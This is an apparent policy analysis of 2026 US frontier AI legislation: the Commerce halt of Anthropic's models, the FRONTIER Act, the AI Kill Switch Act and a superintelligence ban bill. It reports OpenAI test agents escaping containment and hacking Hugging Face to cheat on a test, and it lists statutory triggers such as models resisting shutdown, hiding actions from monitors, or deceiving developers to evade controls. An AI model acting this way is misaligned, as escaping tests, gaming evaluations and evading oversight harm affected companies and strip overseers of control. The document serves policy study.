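Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, then asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source said officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

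OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and expected a staggered release. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the June 26 launch to about 20 companies. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default," partly because the process kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems. According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), the White House cleared the wider launch after further testing, and OpenAI scheduled it for July 9.

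OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, but after June 12 it had good reason to think that refusing could bring an order too. The administration official who spoke to Axios about Mythos had said that any future model at that level would have to go through the government before release. In practice this was a pre-release review, even though the June 2 order had called the arrangement voluntary.

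The government can therefore already stop a model without publishing a test, setting a deadline or offering a clear way to appeal. The Commerce letter had no end date, whereas a provisional emergency order issued under the FRONTIER Act on June 12 would have lapsed on July 27.

This power also has gaps. Export law controls what foreigners receive, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality might keep serving Americans. Export rules generally exempt technology and software that anyone can obtain freely, so they would be hard to use against a published open-weight model. They also give the government no right to examine a model that a developer has not yet offered to anyone else.

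### A statute to add power, or to limit it

People who want a stronger law point to those gaps. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues that voters want the government to step in. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) cites a poll, taken before the halt, in which 87 percent of respondents wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The question was about the power to block a known threat, so the result does not show support for testing every model.

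According to Just Security's legal analysis, Commerce may have no tool except private, one-off orders unless the administration considers broader safety rules. A testing law would let officials look for dangerous weaknesses before a model's launch, when a fix disrupts fewer people.

Others see the halt mainly as a reason to restrain the government. Dean Ball, who had worked briefly in the Trump administration, called it "simply cartoonish" and said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or an extreme view of national security. The suspicion of hostility had a basis, because earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that the dispute and the halt were connected, and the limits on OpenAI's model two weeks later suggest that the models'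 capabilities mattered too. But without published criteria, the administration could not show that it would have treated another company the same way.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order might make AI companies less open with the government about their models. A company that fears a sudden shutdown over evidence of a weakness has a reason to share less of that evidence. Voluntary testing depends on companies being open, so unpredictable orders could weaken it. A mandate would reduce the problem by requiring disclosure, though testers would still rely on developers to explain how their models work.

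The halt also alarmed American allies. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. French politicians said the episode showed the danger of depending on technology that another government can switch off. Foreign customers who no longer trust access to American models may build their own, or download Chinese ones that nobody can withdraw. The argument from competition with China therefore also counts against sudden halts. A law with known criteria and time limits would reassure these customers more than a promise that the system is voluntary.

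A single statute could both add to the government's power and limit it. Anthropic objected to the June order but wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It is harder to say whether such a law would replace the export-control power or exist alongside it. If Northmere passed a 30-day NSA review and Commerce could still send it a letter three days after launch, the review would give the company little certainty.

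### Trump's position since June

Trump has sometimes left open the possibility of new rules. On July 29, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, he said "We're looking at controls," but added that he did not want the United States to "come in second to China" (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*, 2026). He also said that China had "virtually no controls," although Chinese companies need clearance before they launch many AI services. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that on September 13 he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics.

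The next day he took a harder line, writing in a social media post that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," as quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. The post also mocked Amodei as someone the administration had already stopped from doing "bad, or potentially bad, things." RedState's *Trump* (2026), a commentary on a conservative website, interprets this as a reference to the June halt, which it suggests Trump sees as proof that he can police the companies without new rules. Yet on June 19, a week into the halt, Trump had said that Anthropic "behaved very responsibly," according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security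 Threat* (2026).

On September 29, Trump said at an event that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. After lunch with AI executives that day, he praised their "self-policing" and said "we automatically have regulation" through the Justice Department and the FBI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Those agencies mostly investigate crimes after they happen, and neither is set up to test whether a new model is safe to release.

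The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text of the four-part accord that Trump and the executives signed. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports. The accord is broader than the June 2 order because it covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. It also applies during training, so it addresses accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before any release.

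But the quoted commitments give the government no role in testing and include no penalty. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended," so a badly designed control could still pass. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei, who signed the accord, said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion."

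None of these statements includes a threat to veto a testing bill, and the accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump would most easily accept a bill that made the accord's outside audits mandatory, since he has already endorsed them as a voluntary step. Mandatory review before release would be harder to reconcile with his promise not to stifle AI, although his administration imposed something close to it on GPT-5.6. He may also resist the FRONTIER Act, which would narrow his existing powers by restricting other executive action against models. Companies might welcome that limit after the June halt, but it would remove some of the authority that Trump cites as the reason no new law is needed.

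## The FRONTIER Act: outside audits and emergency orders

In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models with a power that Congress had written for exports. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which would give the Secretary of Commerce an explicit power to stop a model, with a legal standard and time limits. The bill would also send licensed outside assessors into the largest AI companies, but it would not require anyone to test or approve a model before release.

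Obernolte is an unusual sponsor for such a bill. Trump has endorsed him several times, but he also has a master's degree in AI and made his fortune in video games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that he supported the 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws and spent months looking for a Democratic partner on preemption. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded her to join him. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats cosponsored the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte presents it as compatible with the race against China, saying it would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

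### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous three years.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and a report to Commerce within 72 hours of learning about a critical safety incident |
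| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit of whether the company follows it, registration, and regular summaries of the dangers from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Assessment by a licensed independent verification organization, with a report at least every six months |

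About five companies would fall into the top tier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute. The institute welcomes the lack of a revenue test in the lowest tier. Under the June draft, a well-funded company with no products for sale could have trained frontier models without having any obligations to the government.

The heavier duties still depend on both revenue and spending. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue. It would stay in the lowest tier, which requires no safety framework or audit. King suggests that meeting either threshold should be enough to trigger the heavier duties.

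The 72-hour rule covers four kinds of incident. The first three are unauthorized access to a model's weights, a developer's loss of control of a model, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as a loss of control, though the bill does not define that term. But the 72 hours begin only when the developer has enough facts to believe an incident has happened. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for roughly a week, so its report might not have been due until about the tenth day.

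A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive these reports but could not subpoena documents to check them. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* compares this with aviation, where one office collects confidential safety reports and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes with subpoena power. The lack of subpoena power matters less for very large developers, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of one at any time and see the assessor's evidence without redactions.

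### Release without approval

In every tier, a developer may publish its report on a new model at the moment of release, so nobody in the government has to read the report first. Suppose Northmere, the fictional developer, has earned $2 billion and spent $4 billion on AI over three years, which puts it in the middle tier.

The safety framework doesn't add an approval step either. Northmere would have to explain how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release or use internally, but it would set its own danger thresholds and make the decision itself. The framework rule could still improve on current state law. Bullock says xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, and could require more detail.

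Registration is the closest the bill comes to a license. A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day. But the statement covers only the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject it because a model is dangerous.

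Critics of the bill object to leaving this decision with the developer. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson argues that the companies judging whether a risk is acceptable would have a strong incentive to release risky models. But the lack of an approval step also makes the bill hard to oppose on grounds of competition with China. Audits and reports take staff time, but developers never have to wait for them before releasing a finished model, so the routine duties should barely reduce the American lead.

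### The test of acceptable risk

The licensed assessors would judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each of them is. In other words, a model passes if

expected benefits > probability of a catastrophe × harm if it happens.

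Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits a year, and the potential catastrophe is an attack that would kill 10,000 people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the harm comes to $100 billion. The model then passes as long as the chance of such an attack is below 5 percent a year. If the expected benefits were $20 billion a year, the model could pass with an annual chance of almost 20 percent. The test sets no upper limit on danger, so it allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

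The bill also does not explain how to measure either side, or specify whose benefits count or over what period. An assessor could count staying ahead of China as a benefit, which would bring the competition argument into the safety test.

A second weakness is that the test compares total benefits with total expected harm. Suppose the chance of an attack is 4 percent and a filter costing $1 million would cut it to 1 percent. The filter would prevent $3 billion in expected harm, but the model passes without it because its $5 billion in benefits already exceeds the $4 billion in expected harm. Under ordinary negligence law, a court would ask why the company had not installed the cheap safeguard.

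The Under Secretary could fix much of this through regulation. The office would set minimum requirements for assessments and approve each assessor's methods, so it could require assessors to look for cheap safeguards. A fixed limit on risk would have its own problems, because nobody can yet measure the chance of a catastrophe precisely.

### What an assessor could do

An assessor would have access to a company's records, staff and systems, including models that the company uses only internally. The assessor would send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain what it has done or will do about any problems, and the assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on that answer. The company would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

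The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond. But its list of violations does not include failing the test. A company could reply that it disagrees with the assessor, publish the summary and go on selling the model. Bullock saw a similar problem in the June draft, which might not have required a developer that followed the procedures to act on an auditor's advice. The bill does let the government fine a company for breaking its own safety framework.

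Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. The regulations might provide some, since they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action," but a court could doubt that such a short phrase lets Commerce force a company to make changes.

Assessors would also have mixed incentives, because each company chooses and hires its own. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent assessor. But a developer may also want a lenient one. Bullock predicts that auditors will compete to be lenient under Illinois's audit law, because companies pay them and the state cannot supervise them closely.

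Licensing is meant to prevent this. Before licensing an assessor, Commerce would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. Commerce would have to revoke the license if models the assessor had verified turned out to fail the test, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. Assessors would therefore have good reason to put their warnings in writing. They would have less reason to fear lawsuits, because victims of a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

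All of this depends on an office that does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the tasks the Under Secretary would have, including writing the rules, licensing assessors, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders. The Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and the bill provides no money beyond registration fees. Bullock argues that Congress should start now because federal expertise takes years to build. That argument also supports funding the office. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that it can supply testing methods, but the bill does not mention CAISI.

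### The emergency order, day by day

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step in an emergency by explaining why in writing.

Suppose criminals start using Northmere's model against hospitals on May 20, 2027, and the Secretary issues a provisional order that day.

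| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | May 20 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | May 23 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 10 | May 30 | Last day for Northmere to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | June 29 | Last day for a decision, if Northmere asked on May 30 |
| 43 | July 2 | The Secretary issues a final order (in this example) |
| 45 | July 4 | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final one |
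| 133 | September 30 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination for the provisional order, but a final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, so an order could last for years if the danger persisted. Northmere could ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days.

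Northmere would benefit from requesting a hearing quickly, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the decision on the hearing. If Northmere applied on May 21, the decision would be due by June 20, and the order would end by June 27 unless a final order replaced it.

The Secretary can issue a final order only after any hearing request is decided and before the provisional order lapses. If the decision were still pending on July 4, Northmere could put its model back on sale, and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

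At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show Northmere the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary would also make the decision and could choose the hearing officer. Until there was a final order, a court could review the provisional one only on a claim that section 8 itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. For up to 45 days, only the department that stopped the model could rule on most objections. If courts treat releasing a model as speech, this delay could be hard to reconcile with *Freedman v. Maryland*, which requires prompt review by a judge.

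After a final order, Northmere could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Either side could then appeal within 30 days.

The fine for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million a day. If Northmere kept its model online from May 20 to July 4, the total could reach $450 million. Anyone who willfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

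The competition argument is stronger against emergency orders than against audits, because an order can also stop training and internal use. A provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days. At the pace METR measured, the length of task that the best models can complete grows about 2.3-fold in that time. But an order would hold back only one company while its American rivals kept working. The American lead over China would shrink by the full 135 days only if that company was far ahead of the others.

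An order would also be less effective against open-weight models. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. If Northmere had published its weights on May 3, the order could make it stop distributing them but would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded a copy.

### Whether an order could come before any misuse

The Secretary can act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk," which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition requires only that the chance be present or impending, so the disaster itself may be far off.

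On May 2, the day before its release, Northmere's model already has the weakness that would let criminals use it to attack hospitals. If such an attack could seriously injure more than 50 people, the release the next morning would create a catastrophic risk. Under the literal reading, the Secretary could stop the release before anyone had misused the model.

Northmere would argue for a narrower reading. Under the literal reading, almost every catastrophic risk that exists today is "present," so the word "imminent" adds very little. Judges try to give every word in a statute some effect, so they might conclude that Congress meant a disaster close at hand, such as an attack that someone is already preparing. The Secretary would then have to wait for signs of such a disaster.

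Precedents support both sides. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court followed a statute's own definition of "whistleblower" even though the word's ordinary meaning is broader. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to narrow a very broad definition. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the Secretary could not settle the question by regulation.

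Most commentators treat the emergency power as a last resort. King approves of letting Commerce step in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom sees that limit as a weakness and asks for tools that work before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill's definition of imminent catastrophic risk gives the Secretary more room to act than either suggests. But a Secretary who expected a lawsuit might still wait for evidence of an attack, so the sponsors should state in the text that an order doesn't require anyone to have misused the model or be preparing to.

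The bill's other conditions could matter just as much. In the June case, the Secretary would have had to find a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Help with a cyberweapon counts only if it is "not publicly available." Anthropic could have argued that other models on the market offered the same help. The government could have pointed to another clause, which excludes public information only if people can find it in a source other than an AI model of this kind. The bill does not make clear which clause takes precedence.

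Even a Secretary with clear authority can't act on a danger without knowing about it. Assessors must alert the Secretary within 72 hours, but only top-tier companies have to hire an assessor. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that nobody has a duty to pass on warnings about smaller developers, and that the Secretary never has to act on a warning. Northmere is in the middle tier, so its auditor could find the weakness and mention it only in a yearly report.

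### The only route, even for the president

Only section 8 would let any federal official, including the president, stop or restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials could not rely on another law unless it expressly referred to section 8.

Section 8 would have ruled out the June letter to Anthropic if fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of the reason for the letter. But officials could avoid section 8 by giving a different reason. In June, Commerce relied partly on a rule about products that might reach foreign military intelligence services. A future Secretary could cite that rule again, and a court would have to work out the real motive.

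The clause could also make it harder to act on the most urgent dangers than on lesser ones. An official who feared an imminent catastrophe would have to make findings and meet deadlines, while one who cited a smaller or more distant danger could still send an export letter with no end date. A company wanting protection from sudden halts would need a clause covering all safety grounds.

During an attack, several agencies would have to act together. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would handle defense and the FBI would investigate, but only Commerce could order the developer to shut the model down. The bill does not specify how the agencies would coordinate.

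### What states would lose

Section 9 would override state laws on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and apply general laws on consumer protection or civil rights. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. The override is much narrower than the one in the June draft, which would have covered any state law specifically about developing AI models.

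Bullock had asked for something close to this. He called the June draft "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause, but said he would accept a one-to-one exchange in which federal audits and reports replaced the state versions. According to King, Bullock later called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

But Section 9 would also stop states from requiring outside approval of a model before its release, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. This would prevent California, for example, from testing models before release, and the bill provides no federal test or approval step instead.

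The clause also covers more developers than the federal duties do, because it protects anyone who builds an AI model, including companies that use far fewer than 10^26 operations. Carson worries that courts could apply it to laws that protect patients and consumers, and the wording gives some support to that worry. The part on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not just catastrophic ones. A state law requiring the developer of a small medical model to report injuries to patients might therefore be blocked, even though no federal reporting duty would replace it.

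The bill would also end state powers before some of the federal requirements begin. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, states would lose their powers that day. Public reports on new models would start the same day, but large developers would not need a safety framework or an audit until March 1, 2028. If Commerce licensed the first assessor able to take new clients on December 1, 2027, the largest companies would have until December 1, 2028, to hire one. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement begins.

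The bill may not preempt existing state laws. It bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations," and a state could argue that obligations already in force are not new. Rep. Trahan's office takes the other view in its summary, which names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. Defining "new" in the bill would settle the question.

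Unlike the June draft, the bill does not end preemption after three years. It also has no clause linking preemption to the federal duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that if a court struck down the disclosure rules, for instance on free speech grounds, the ban on state rules could remain in force. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a federal law should override state frontier laws only if it meets certain minimum conditions.

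The sponsors also dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. An employee could still report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it. State laws protecting whistleblowers would probably remain in force, since section 9 covers what developers must disclose rather than how they treat their staff.

### From eleven bills to the November rewrite

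The FRONTIER Act has moved more slowly than the eleven other bills split off from the June draft, which have cleared a committee. LegiScan lists no action on it after its referral to committee on July 23. According to Saxena, Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the safety bill in November, and that the bills could be combined into one for a floor vote in December.

By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one and would expand the reporting of safety incidents. It would also require disclosures and audits when a company relies on AI to develop its next models with little human involvement (recursive self-improvement). The July text already requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, but it does not single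 out this use.

The change to preemption would alter the bargain most. The July bill already has the same general 72-hour deadline for incident reports as New York. Under the rewrite, New York could shorten its deadline to 24 hours and enforce it, while the federal deadline would override California's 15-day one. Overriding weaker laws does little to help companies, because a developer that meets the federal deadline has usually met the weaker ones too. Companies would lose most of the uniformity the July bill offered, and Obernolte would lose much of the preemption he had sought for years.

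Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. With at least 259 House seats in January, Democrats could pass her version there without Republican votes. They would still need four Republican senators to end debate, and having Obernolte's name on the bill would make them easier to find.

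## The AI Kill Switch Act and the proposed ban on superintelligence

Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, the same day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would create its own power to stop AI models. Two days before they introduced it, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents running on its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face.

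### What Congress did after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Roll Call, the agents it tested ran on a version of GPT and a model the company had not yet released. They got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

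Members of both parties soon cited the break-in as a reason to pass bills they already supported. Obernolte told a hearing that it "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission." Anthropic then reported that its models had also gotten into outside systems three times. Trahan responded, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," and called for hearings on the FRONTIER Act. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the break-in had pushed lawmakers toward requiring incident reports and pre-deployment testing.

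Lieu, too, had a text ready before OpenAI's disclosure. The posted text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is timestamped July 13, eight days before the disclosure, although his office's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the break-in and to the June halt of Anthropic's models.

Gottheimer and Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN. The same day, Hawley, as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported that he called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue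 behavior, and that he demanded documents by October 1. Also in September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. None of this had produced a law by early December.

Research on earlier crises helps explain why attention came so much faster than legislation. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argued that a crisis briefly opens a "window" in which advocates attach solutions they already have to a problem everyone has just noticed. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) found that disasters change policy mainly where organized groups are ready to use them. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Congress took about 17 months to pass an oil pollution law it had debated for more than a decade.

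Drug regulation is a closer precedent for a testing mandate. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress had been debating a new drug law since 1933, and in 1938 it required companies to show the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. An application took effect after 60 days unless the government objected. Congress ended this default approval in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had injured thousands of babies, most of them abroad.

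The thalidomide case suggests that a disaster can change American law even if it happens mainly in other countries. But the victims were children with visible injuries, whereas the Hugging Face break-in caused no reported deaths. These examples are also cases where the law changed, and Congress has let many other technology proposals lapse. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* notes that a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards over three years, and that Congress did little to follow up.

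### Who would need an off switch

The Kill Switch Act covers AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at the going price of cloud computing. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Because the bill measures training in dollars, a company could use twice as much computation before the bill applied if cloud prices fell by half.

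The revenue rule could also exempt new models by accident. Northmere, the fictional developer, releases its model on May 3, 2027, so the model earned nothing in 2026. If courts counted each model's revenue separately, the bill could not apply to Northmere's model until January 2028. Adding up the revenue from all of a company's large models would make more sense. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Homeland Security agency that would run the program, could settle this when it updates the definitions each year.

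Within 90 days of enactment, the agency would have to require covered companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. A company that only publishes its model's weights would probably not be covered.

Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. The ordinary penalty would be up to $2 million a day, but a company that corrects a minor or technical violation within 30 days would owe nothing.

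### When Homeland Security could use it

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a model after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident "has occurred." Any of these would count:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
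- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Three of the four require no damage, so a single hidden action could be enough. The order must be proportionate, though, and might limit only a few accounts. Defying it could cost a company up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum fine for disobeying a Commerce order under the FRONTIER Act.

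On May 2, the day before Northmere releases the model, Homeland Security could do nothing about the weakness that lets attackers turn it against hospitals, because nothing has happened yet. After criminals start using the model on May 20, the Secretary could clearly act once 10 people had died or damage had reached $100 million. The Secretary might act sooner by arguing that the model was pursuing a goal Northmere never intended, but Northmere would reply that a model obeying a criminal is not out of control. The bill defines neither "developer" nor "operator," so the outcome is uncertain.

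If the order came on May 20, Northmere would have until May 22 to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. Northmere would also have until July 19 to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The order would stay in force in the meantime and, unlike an order under the FRONTIER Act, would have no end date.

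### A power to stop models without a duty to test them

The bill would not require companies to test their models, and the government would not test them either. Its definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing." There is a good reason for this, since red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, and companies would have a reason to test less if every success led to a government report. But the exclusion also means a company could find a dangerous weakness before release, tell nobody and still comply.

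Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the exclusion may even keep the bill from covering the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, and one of their models was not yet available outside the company. Homeland Security could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment," and that the agents had left that environment when they attacked a real company. OpenAI could then rely on the phrase "other structured testing," which the bill does not define.

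The bill also fits the June halt poorly. A bypass like the one Amazon's researchers found is not in itself a covered incident, so Homeland Security would have needed evidence that the model had done something on the bill's list. Commerce could still have used its export powers, because the Kill Switch Act does not restrict them. Lieu and Moran say the bill addresses the problems behind both episodes, but it would need to be amended to do so reliably.

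To use the power well, an official would need to know which model was responsible, what else it could do, and whether a partial restriction would be enough. Victims often can't tell which model was involved. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it before the public learned that the agent ran on OpenAI's models. The official would also need to know who depended on the model, since a shutdown could take a defensive tool away from hospitals under attack. Homeland Security could subpoena documents and investigate, but that takes time during an emergency, and earlier test results would give it a starting point.

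Some of the triggers would be hard to judge even with full access. An official would have to decide whether a model had hidden an intention or just failed to log a step. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." The bill also does not expressly require drills, though the agency could require them in its rules. Without drills, a company might discover during an emergency that its switch didn't work. Lieu seems to think the country needs more than a switch, because he is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

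The competition argument has little force against the duty to maintain an off switch, because that duty need not delay a release. Thierer, who had proposed the moratorium on state AI laws, made the argument in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He noted that American law does not govern Chinese systems and compared the bill to the years of approvals that held back American drones. That comparison suits a licensing law better than this bill. His worry that companies would do only the legal minimum is more serious, because the bill rewards them for having a switch rather than for building a model that never needs one.

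Foreign customers might be a bigger concern. Politico noted that in July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. A law with that name would make their job harder, although its conditions would be clearer than the June letter's.

The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. In August, Lieu told CNBC that it had to pass this year. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on November 18. He still hopes for a vote on the bill in the lame-duck session.

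### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded to the same incidents with a far more drastic proposal. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, cites the break-in and notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. The sponsors say the bill would hold the companies to those promises.

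The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction on September 23. A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That definition might have banned products already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The version introduced in September covers systems that exceed human abilities "across most domains," or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the sponsors' release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

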